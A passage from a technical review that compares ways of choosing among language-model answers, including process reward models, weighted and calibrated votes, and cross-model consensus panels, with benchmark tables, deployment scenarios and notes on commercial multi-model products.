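| DeepSeek-7B | 53.7 | 55.7 |

Each PRM did 2 to 3 points better on the model family it is named after. No PRM led on all three generators, which suggests that the gaps don't come from one PRM being better overall. The same pattern appears on MATH-500.

A related experiment suggests that transfer to a new subject is harder than transfer to a new generator. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a network called Precog-RM to predict whether an AI agent's run, a series of actions such as database queries, would complete its task. Precog-RM compares the run with a few labelled runs of the same task, so it isn't a PRM, but it faces a similar transfer problem.

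The network's AUROC averaged 0.795 when it was trained on one model's runs and tested on another's. Training on two models' runs raised this to 0.835, close to the AUROC of about 0.86 when the training data included runs from the model being tested.

New benchmarks were much harder for the network. In a smaller experiment, Gill and colleagues trained it on customer-service tasks and tested it on function-calling and medical tasks. Training lowered its AUROC on the new benchmarks from 0.740 to 0.687, even though it received four successful and four failed runs of each task as examples. This result comes from a single training run, but training did not improve performance on new benchmarks in the main experiments either.

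If PRMs behave similarly, adding solutions from several generators to the training data should help them score solutions from a new generator, but would help little with a new subject.

### Reasoning that corrects itself

A reasoning model may abandon a failed approach and start again. PRM training often treats every step after the first error as wrong, or leaves those steps out. A PRM trained this way has little chance to learn to recognize a successful correction.

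Suppose a solution makes a mistake in its second step and corrects it in the third, and its four steps score 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95. The minimum is 0.10 and the product is 0.08, so the solution scores low even though its answer is correct. Using only the last step's score would give it 0.95, but this works only if the PRM scores the steps after the correction highly. In Lee and colleagues' tests across 14 subjects, changing the rule for combining step scores made little difference.

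In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Step-based verifiers did particularly badly on these solutions, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. Outcome verifiers did better and improved with size.

One possible explanation was that the outcome verifiers had memorized the answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the steps before the final answer with steps from other solutions. The verifiers' performance fell sharply, so they had been using the steps as well as the answer.

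This test doesn't separate solutions that correct a mistake from those that never notice it and reach the right answer by luck. A PRM that gives the lucky ones a low score is working as intended. Those low scores make it less accurate at selecting answers, but they help users who want sound reasoning.

Step scores become less reliable for judging whole solutions as the solutions get longer, even without backtracking. If a PRM wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it accepts every step of a sound solution 74% of the time for 10 steps, 40% for 30 steps and 5% for 100 steps. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's solution score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For an outcome model, the error has an upper limit that does not depend on length.

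When the task was to accept or reject individual MMLU-Pro solutions, the step-based verifiers fell further behind the outcome verifiers as solutions got longer. Length matters less when choosing among candidates, because solutions to the same problem often have similar lengths, so their scores drop by similar amounts. Across subjects, longer average solutions were clearly associated with smaller gains over a majority vote only for the generative step checker (correlation −0.608, compared with −0.058 for the ordinary PRM). The generative checker also had few long solutions in its training data.

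Scoring only the final write-up, as Montgomery and colleagues did, excludes abandoned attempts, but the verifier then misses any mistake the write-up leaves out.

### Weighting votes by scores

A weighted vote gives each answer the total

score(a) = Σ rᵢ, over every candidate i whose answer is a,

where rᵢ is the verifier's score for candidate i. The table shows seven invented candidates.

| Answer | Candidate scores | Votes | Top score | Total score | Total after subtracting 0.5 from each |
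|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 4 | 0.35 | 1.10 | −0.90 |
| 15 | 0.80, 0.70 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

A plain vote returns 12, best-of-N returns 18 and the weighted vote returns 15. Four candidates give 12, but all of them look weak. The answer 18 depends on a single score, which the verifier may have got wrong.

The last column matters when the generator keeps repeating an error. Suppose it produces six more solutions that answer 12, each scoring 0.25. The total for 12 rises from 1.10 to 2.60, and the ordinary weighted vote returns 12. With 0.5 subtracted from each score, the new solutions lower the total for 12 from −0.90 to −2.40, and 15 still wins.

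### Why a plain vote can beat a PRM

Kuang and colleagues worked out the best possible weights under two simplifying assumptions. The candidates are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed, and the generator is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. A candidate with score r should then have the weight

w = log [P(r | right) / P(r | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

Here q is the chance that the generator solves the problem, and m is the number of different answers in the pool. The first term depends on how much more common the score is among right solutions than among wrong ones, and the second on how reliable the generator is.

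If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and every candidate has the same weight, so the best rule is a plain vote, provided that q is greater than 1/m. Best-of-N uses only the top-scoring candidate and ignores how many others reached the same answer. With a weak PRM, agreement among candidates can be better evidence than the scores.

The best weight can also be negative, which means the candidate counts against its own answer. If q is 0.5 and there are five answers, the second term is log 4, or 1.39. A score that is eight times as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones contributes log (1/8), or −2.08, so the weight is −0.69. The ordinary weighted vote cannot count a candidate against its own answer because all its weights are zero or more.

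The exact weights require information that a user doesn't have, such as q for each new problem. Kuang and colleagues therefore tested a simpler rule:

w = logit(r) − logit(b), where logit(x) = log (x / (1 − x)).

Scores below the threshold b count against an answer, and scores above it count in its favor. The value of b was chosen by trying different values on problems with known answers, using 100 problems for MATH-500 and 1,000 for the larger MATH set. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 across five generators, with 112 candidates per problem. The "Calibrated vote" column uses the threshold.

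| PRM | Plain vote | Top score | Weighted vote | Calibrated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM800K, 7B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 53.3 | 59.1 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| Llama "Mistral" PRM, 8B | 53.3 | 49.4 | 53.9 | 54.7 |
| Llama "DeepSeek" PRM, 8B | 53.3 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 57.5 |

Picking the top-scoring candidate did worse than a plain vote with three of the five PRMs. The ordinary weighted vote beat the plain vote with all five, though by less than a percentage point with three of them. With the strongest PRM, picking the top-scoring candidate beat the ordinary weighted vote, which gave poor candidates too much influence. The threshold corrected this and raised accuracy from 57.3% to 59.8%.

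Averaged over all 35 pairs of generator and PRM, the calibrated vote outperformed the ordinary weighted vote with about 21% of the computation on MATH-500 and 37% on MATH. The MATH figure is less reliable because the test problems came from the MATH training set, which was also used to train some of the PRMs. The reported accuracy of the plain vote on MATH also differs between PRMs, although a plain vote doesn't use a PRM.

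The calibration problems came from the same benchmark as the test problems, so the study does not show whether a threshold works in another subject. The threshold probably has to change with the generator, because the best value differed among the five. Kuang and colleagues also tried to train a model to predict the best weights for each problem, but it did not generalize.

### Weighted voting on a fixed budget

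Montgomery and colleagues found similar gains with a stronger generator, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their verifier was an outcome model, so the results apply to weighted voting in general, not to step scores. The table compares ways of choosing among 32 candidates.

| Benchmark | Plain vote | Top score | Weighted vote | Pessimistic vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
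| AIME 2025 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| LiveBench Math | 67.0 | 64.1 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

The pessimistic vote averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty if few candidates support it. With N candidates, of which n give a particular answer, that answer scores

average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1).

With 32 candidates, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.17 for one that appears nine times. The penalty is weaker in small pools. In the seven-candidate example, the answer 18 beats the answer 15 by 0.46 to 0.43, even though only one candidate gives 18.

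On each AIME exam, the gain over a plain vote is less than one problem out of 30. The study's narrow error ranges account only for which candidate answers were chosen, so they don't show how the methods would perform on other problems. GPQA is better evidence. Weighting the votes gained 1.5 points on its science questions, even though the verifier was trained only on mathematics.

Because this verifier needs little computation, almost all of the compute budget can be used to generate candidates. On the 2025 AIME, the score-and-vote methods beat a generative verifier by 6.1 points when each had 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per problem, and by 2.5 points with twice as many. The generative verifier did better only above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem.

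Weighting votes is a less efficient use of compute when the verifier is larger than the generator. Fadeeva and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter PRM to score solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. They estimated that a weighted vote over five samples took 52 trillion operations per problem, while a plain vote over 25 samples took 45 trillion. The plain vote was more accurate on average across the five benchmarks (56.2% to 54.5%), but the weighted vote was more accurate on MATH (78.0% to 76.5%). A user with a small generator and a new subject may therefore get better results by using the PRM's share of the compute to generate more samples.

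Weighting votes by PRM scores can also turn a correct result into a wrong one. A ScienceQA question asks whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. Two of the three samples shown answered yes, but the PRM scored them 0.001 and 0.074. The third answered no because pink is a color unrelated to either word, and it scored 0.416. The plain vote returned yes, but the weighted vote returned no.

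The low scores were partly deserved, because one of the two correct samples argued that pink would not be on the page and then chose "yes" anyway. When correct answers come from bad reasoning, a PRM can score the reasoning accurately and still make the vote less accurate.

### Guiding the generator before the vote

A vote can only choose among the solutions that were generated, so Fadeeva and colleagues' own method uses step scores during generation and then takes a plain vote among the finished solutions. It accepts each proposed step partly at random, which keeps the solutions more varied than in beam search.

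With five guided solutions and up to five proposals for each step, the method averaged 63.1% across the five benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for a weighted vote over 25 samples. The 63.1% comes from the best of four settings for how strongly the scores influence acceptance. At the weakest setting, the method scored 59.5%, almost the same as the weighted vote. The weighted vote used the product of the step scores. Using the minimum instead raised its average to 61.1%, 2.0 points below the guided method's best result.

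Most of the gain remains without the second model, which predicts whether a partial solution will succeed. The guided method averaged 61.8% with the PRM's step scores alone, so a user could skip the extra rollouts needed to train the second model and lose only 1.3 points.

### What the combinations require, and using several models

The table lists what each method needs beyond a trained verifier and a pool of candidates.

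| Method | Extra labelled data | Extra access |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | None | None |
| Pessimistic vote | None, unless the user tunes the penalty | None |
| Calibrated vote | 100 to 1,000 problems with known answers, for each pair of generator and PRM | None |
| Guided generation, then a plain vote | Ten rollouts from each partial solution, checked against known answers, to train the second model | Control of the generator after every step |

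All of these tests combined a verifier with samples from one generator at a time. If a PRM weights votes from a panel of different models, the same score may mean different things for different members. Kuang and colleagues found that the best threshold depended on the generator, so each panel member would probably need its own. Setting those thresholds would require graded problems, so consensus would no longer be label-free. The PRM would also need every member's working as input, which commercial providers often hide.

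Kallem's network for deciding which of three models to trust is a partial example of such a combination, because it used another model's rating of the reasoning instead of scores from a trained PRM.

A simpler combination would keep Liu's panel vote but break ties by PRM score instead of by an answer's frequency in the pool. The PRM would then compare candidates from a single generator, so its scores would not need to be comparable across models. Liu did not test this. It could not have raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, where consensus already matched the oracle. On GPQA, it could have answered at most 34 more questions correctly, and only where the panel's votes were tied.

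## In which deployments can each selector be used?

Privacy rules, missing labels or the form of the answers usually rule out some selectors, regardless of their accuracy. The remaining selectors are worth testing against a stronger single model on a few hundred real questions, because that model may beat them all. For each of six common cases, the table lists the deciding requirement and the selector to try first.

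| Situation | Deciding requirement | Try first |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers in a new subject, through an API | No step labels for the subject | Cross-model consensus |
| Confidential data that may go to only one hosted model | No second model | Self-consistency, perhaps with a PRM on the user's own machine |
| High-volume mathematics service with graded answers | Low cost per question | A vote weighted by PRM scores |
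| Code that can run | Good test inputs | Tests, then agreement between program outputs |
| Proofs and reports | No answers to match | A verifier that looks for errors, then an expert |
| An agent whose actions have side effects | Only one real attempt | Agreement on each proposed action before the agent takes it |

### Short answers in a new subject

An importer that asks commercial models for the customs code of each product it buys could use a panel, which needs neither step labels nor visible reasoning. The codes are short, so a program can match them once the number of digits to compare is set. A PRM would have little to score because the models hide their reasoning, and if no released PRM covers customs law, the importer would also have to pay for step labels.

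The importer should choose models of similar strength and start with two, calling more only when those two disagree. Extra models help mainly on hard questions. Liu averaged accuracy over every possible panel of each size. From two models to six, average accuracy rose from 41% to 73% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 96% to 99% on GSM8K. If one model is much stronger than the rest, the importer should use it alone.

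### Confidential data and one approved model

A hospital that has approved only one hosted model cannot use cross-model consensus, a limitation that Liu acknowledges. Some hosts offer models from several developers, but a second developer's models may need separate approval. For example, according to Microsoft, an administrator must allow Anthropic's models before staff can use Claude in Researcher, the Microsoft 365 Copilot tool that writes research reports.

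Self-consistency needs no new approval. The hospital can also run a PRM on its own machine if the hosted model writes out its steps. A PRM trained on mathematics would be a doubtful choice for clinical questions. The generative verifiers that Lee and colleagues trained on many subjects did better on medical questions, but they run more slowly. A hospital with enough hardware to run several open-weight models can also use a panel, because no data leaves the building.

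### A high-volume mathematics service

A tutoring service with thousands of past questions and their correct answers can label steps with rollouts and tune a calibrated vote. It can also spread the cost over many users. Liu, who otherwise favors consensus, accepts that a trained verifier "remains economical" where such data and a hosted PRM already exist. The service should test a released PRM before paying to train its own.

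Developers should also check how many errors the model still makes, since no selector can gain much when the model is nearly always right. A PRM may still be useful to a tutor because, unlike a vote on final answers, it can flag a wrong step in a solution that ends in the right answer.

### Code that can run

Good tests are a better selector than either agreement or a PRM, because they check what the program does. Without good tests, the system can compare the outputs of several models' programs. In Liu's programming test, the best model alone did slightly better than the panel, so it makes sense to keep the strongest model's program and treat different outputs from the others as a warning. A person can then work out the right output for one input on which the programs differ, which is usually quicker than reading all the code.

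Harder problems leave more to gain from selecting among models' answers. Chen tested 18 models on 63 difficult programming-contest problems. The best model solved 82.5% of them, and all but five (92.1%) were solved by at least one model, so perfect selection would have added 9.6 points. With so few problems, these figures are rough.

### Proofs and reports

A vote on final answers can't pick out a valid proof, so the system has to judge the argument. If someone can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it. Gupta and colleagues point out that someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

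For ordinary written proofs, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use a verifier to reduce the number of bad proofs that experts have to read. It works in three steps:

1. A model splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts, and looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part.
2. A validator checks each suspected error several times. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof.
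3. The system scores the proof by its worst suspected error, meaning the one that the largest share of checks called serious. It rejects proofs above a threshold and sends the rest to an expert.

Checking one suspected error is easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, one model separated right from wrong cases with an AUROC of 0.90 when it judged specific errors and 0.68 when it judged entire proofs.

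The table compares this method with a simpler one, which has a model judge the whole proof many times and counts the rejections. Each method could reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. The last two columns give the calculated number of proofs an expert would read for each valid one found, if only 5% of the user's proofs were valid.

| Method | Invalid proofs rejected, Putnam100 | Invalid proofs rejected, FirstProof-Eval | Proofs read per valid one, Putnam100 | Proofs read per valid one, FirstProof-Eval |
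|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts on the whole proof | 38.4% | 35.9% | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Error search and validator | 70.4% | 58.0% | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| The same, with a trained validator | 89.6% | 62.3% | 3.1 | 8.5 |

Training the validator helped far more on Putnam100, which has competition problems, than on FirstProof-Eval, which has research problems. On a third benchmark, training slightly lowered the rejection rate, from 84.7% to 83.2%. The validator judges one suspected error instead of scoring every step, so it is not a PRM, but training it also required labels. Nie and colleagues obtained these from known valid proofs and from a model that could see reference solutions.

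The 5% limit applies to the benchmarks' own proofs. A new user would need some graded proofs to set the threshold, which may reject a different share of valid proofs in another field.

Reports are even harder to judge, because an accurate report can still leave out something important. A verifier can check for false claims or unsupported steps, but a person has to decide whether the report answers the question.

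### An agent that gets one attempt

A customer-service agent can propose several actions and have a selector choose one before any is carried out, which is necessary because the agent can't issue five refunds and then keep the best one. A program can match a proposal such as "Refund $40 on order 1182" across models because it consists of an action and two values. An email to the customer is much harder to match.

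Small risks add up over a long task. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 85% of actions, and 0.5% of its unanimous choices are wrong, as on MATH-500. If the actions are independent, the agent will complete ten of them without a disagreement only 20% of the time, and about 5% of those runs will include a wrong action. The user can reduce interruptions by requiring agreement only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions. Steps that only read information don't need agreement because the agent can safely repeat them.

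A PRM trained on agents' past runs could score the proposed actions instead. The network that Gill and colleagues trained on such runs predicted success less well on new kinds of task than it had before training, so a user would need evidence that the PRM works on their own kind of task. If a realistic copy of the system exists, the agent can try several complete runs there, and either selector can choose one to carry out on the real system.

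### Test the options at the same cost

The user can compare whichever selectors remain as follows:

1. Draw about 400 recent questions at random from real use, and have someone who knows the subject write the correct answers before seeing any model's reply.
2. Use 100 of them to choose the models, prompts and thresholds, and keep the other 300 for the comparison.
3. Run each model several times on every question. Save the full replies, the exact model version, the date and the number of tokens.
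4. Compare the best single model, self-consistency, the panel and any available PRM at the same cost per question.
5. Check by hand the questions on which the options give different results.

The saved replies can be reused for many comparisons, since a program can calculate how any panel would have voted without calling the models again. Grading is likely to be most of the expense. In Chen's core experiments, running 15 models on 100 to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks cost about $47. At five minutes a question, an expert would need about 33 hours to write 400 answers.

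At the invented prices from the earlier break-even calculation, twelve candidates and a three-model panel cost 5.4 cents per question. The table shows what else the user could buy for that amount.

| Option | What 5.4 cents buys |
|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus | 12 candidates and 3 panel solutions |
| Self-consistency with the cheap generator | 27 samples |
| PRM | 22 candidates with a score for each |
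| The most expensive panel member alone | One answer of 4,500 tokens instead of 2,000 |

If exactly one of two options is right on 10% of questions, a test of 300 questions can reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about 5 percentage points or more. When the results are closer than that, the user may as well choose the option that is cheaper or easier to maintain.

### Could any vote repay its cost?

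The same grades show whether a panel is worth considering, because its gain over the best member cannot exceed that member's error rate minus the all-wrong rate, which is the share of problems every member gets wrong. Chen allows for a small sample by using the low end of the 95% range for the all-wrong rate. On MATH-500, the best model was wrong on 16.4% of problems and the low end was 3.0%, so the gain could be at most 13.4 points.

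If the panel adds 3 cents to the cost of each question, a gain of 13.4 percentage points covers that cost only if each extra correct answer is worth at least 3 / 0.134 = 22 cents. If it is worth less, no voting rule can make the panel worth its cost. With a model that is already right 98% of the time, the gain cannot exceed 2 points, even if at least one model is right on every question, so each extra correct answer would have to be worth at least $1.50.

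The best model's accuracy is also an estimate, so a cautious buyer would use the low end of its range too. The buyer should also measure how often all the models on the planned panel fail together, because Chen's all-wrong rate comes from 67 models, and four of them would all fail together more often.

Even when a panel passes this test, a real system may achieve little of the possible gain. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, perfect selection among Chen's 15 models would have added 4.4 points to the best model's accuracy. Chen trained a router, a program that reads the question and picks one model to answer it. The router achieved about 9% of that gain, which could have been chance. When GPT-5-mini was used as the router and given a summary of each model's strengths, it sent every question to the best single model, so accuracy did not improve.

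The bound covers votes, routers and cascades, because they always return one member's answer. It doesn't cover a system that writes a new answer from several replies, since the new answer could be right even if every reply was wrong.

### When should the system decline to answer?

A system can be set up to answer only the questions on which its models agree and pass the rest to a person. Liu's four-model panel was unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 questions and right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, it was unanimous on 13.1% of questions and right on only 76.9% of those.

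Liu also reports results for accepting any answer that at least three members gave. On MATH-500, this raises coverage to 94% and lowers accuracy only to 98.5%. The extra answers are much less accurate than that average, so the next table shows the groups separately, using counts calculated from Liu's percentages.

| Members giving the chosen answer | MATH-500 problems | Right | GPQA questions | Right |
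|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 425 | 99.5% | 26 | 77% |
| Three | 46 | 89% | 36 | 64% |
| One or two | 29 | 48% | 136 | 22% |

The user should decide separately for each group whether to accept its answers or send them to a person for review. If a review costs R, a wrong answer costs W and the reviewer is always right, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below R/W. With a $5 review and a $20 loss from each error, the limit is 25%, so the system should accept answers from three members on MATH-500. If an error costs $100, the limit is 5% and the system should accept only unanimous answers.

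The GPQA figures are much less certain. Two of the six unanimous errors were only differences in format, and correcting them raises the accuracy from 77% to 85%. Even without grading problems, the sample is only 26 questions, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 56% to 91%. The panel made no unanimous errors on the two AIMEs, but it was unanimous on only 16 of those problems, so the true error rate of its unanimous answers could be as high as 20%.

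### Agreement within one model

A user with only one model can sample it repeatedly and decline to choose an answer when the samples differ, but this can work badly. Ding analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 runners in a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% range 40% to 56%). The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so declining to answer when agreement was below 80% improved accuracy by only about four points. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall and less often overconfident. Asking it to reason step by step cut the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28% without reducing coverage.

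GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length before it answers, so current reasoning models may behave differently. Those who ran the test also wrote their own prompts. Nearly all the agreement was among samples from one model, so the results do not show how well a panel of different models would work. Ding found that the order of the options explained part of the models' consistency on GPQA. A user can reduce that effect by shuffling the options between samples.

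Other results are more favorable to agreement within one model. In Chen's test, agreement among five samples from GPT-5-nano separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. Sending the questions with the least consistent answers to Claude Opus 4.8 beat sending the same number at random by 11.4 points. In Liu's matched-accuracy test on the 2024 AIME, samples from one model were less accurate than a panel of the same size, but their agreement better predicted which answers were right, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC. Agreement within one model may therefore be more useful for deciding when to decline to answer than for choosing an answer, but users have to measure this on their own questions.

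### Declining after a step check

A step checker can also decline to certify an answer, but a missing certification doesn't always mean it found a problem. In Gupta and colleagues' test on the 2025 AIME, the system certified 19 of 90 attempts, and 18 of those answers were right. Of the other 71, two were recorded as declines and 69 were execution errors. Users should log declines and execution errors separately, because repeating a crashed attempt may help, while a rejected argument needs a different solution or human review.

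The system sometimes certified an answer only after adding an assumption, such as a standard choice of units. On GPQA, 96.3% of the answers it certified without an added assumption were right, compared with 78.4% of those that needed one. The two groups contain different questions, so the assumptions may not have caused the lower accuracy, but reviewers can easily use them to decide which answers to check first.

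### What products do with several models

Several products now send one question to models from different companies, but most do not count votes. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced Model Council in February 2026. Each query goes to several models, for example Gemini 3.0, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Another model compares their replies and writes a combined answer that shows where they differ (*Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*). According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), Perplexity introduced it because models have different strengths and users find it hard to know which to choose.

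A model merges the three replies into one answer, so a two-to-one majority does not decide the result. The merging model may adopt the minority answer or introduce a new error. A buyer would want to know how often the merged answer is better than the best of the three replies.

OneAnswerAI, a mobile app, also merges replies from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* describes the app as accepting only information supported by consensus. That sounds like a vote on individual facts. Two models can repeat the same mistake, and they can also word the same fact differently, so the rule for matching facts matters as much as it does for short answers.

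Microsoft's Researcher offers two ways to use GPT and Claude together. Model Council runs both on the same question, keeps both reports and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. The user chooses between the reports, and Microsoft describes no vote. Critique is closer to judging. Microsoft's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) explains that Critique separates writing a report from evaluating it, and Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* specifies that Claude reviews what GPT has written.

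Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft as saying that Researcher now scores 13.8% higher on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports. That figure alone doesn't show whether the gain comes from using another company's model or from an extra round of review.

CheyX's *Ask the AIs*, a free service, relies more fully on judging. Six models answer a question, then each scores the others' anonymized answers out of 100. The service ignores any score a model gives its own answer and uses the remaining scores to pick a winner. If the six models share an error, they could all give high scores to the same wrong answer.

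A small vote-counting tool in Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) prompts 12 models for their top three choices, such as the best castles in Ireland, and adds up the results like an Olympic medal table. It uses Google's Gemini Flash to match different names for the same answer, such as "Rock of Cashel" and "Cashel Rock". These are questions of taste, so agreement can't show that an answer is right. The five Chinese models agreed with the rest of the panel more than the six American ones did, with average scores of 0.47 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a different mix of models might produce different winners.

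It is harder to tell whether a commercial service uses a PRM, because the selection would happen before the user sees a reply. A developer may also use a PRM only to train a model, not when the model answers. Verifiers are used more visibly in research. Nie and colleagues ran their error-finding method on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them. The method also helped an AI mathematics system settle three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a major area of modern mathematics, and experts confirmed the proofs.

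### Keeping the selector reliable when models change

Providers retire models, so each hosted model in a panel adds a retirement date to watch. In July 2025, for example, the automation company UiPath announced in its *Release notes* that three Perplexity models were no longer available, and told customers to replace them to keep their automations running. If a panel has four models and each is replaced about once a year, the user will need to repeat the test roughly every three months.

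A stronger replacement model may still make the panel worse, for example by making more of the same mistakes as another member. The user should rerun the saved questions with the new panel and measure both average accuracy and the number of unanimous errors. The user should also add some new questions each time, since the old ones may have entered a model's training data or become too easy.

A PRM on the user's own machine does not change, but the generator whose output it scores may. If the generator changes, the user has to check the PRM's accuracy again and reset any threshold for a calibrated vote.

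Good records make these checks much cheaper. Chen found a fault in the answer-grading program after the experiments had run, and could regrade every saved reply without paying for new ones. Ding's runners had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding had to repeat part of the study with date-stamped versions to check the main result. In that smaller test, on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

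Between tests, a user can track the panel's agreement rate without new labels. If a panel is normally unanimous on 85% of questions, a fall to 80% over 1,000 questions is too large to be chance. Either a model or the mix of questions has probably changed, and a fresh graded sample can show which. A rise in agreement is also worth checking with a graded sample, because the models may have become more accurate or merely more alike.

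Each retest should also include the newest single models. Chen estimates that the cost of a given level of frontier capability fell about 14-fold between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, one new model may soon match last year's panel for less money.
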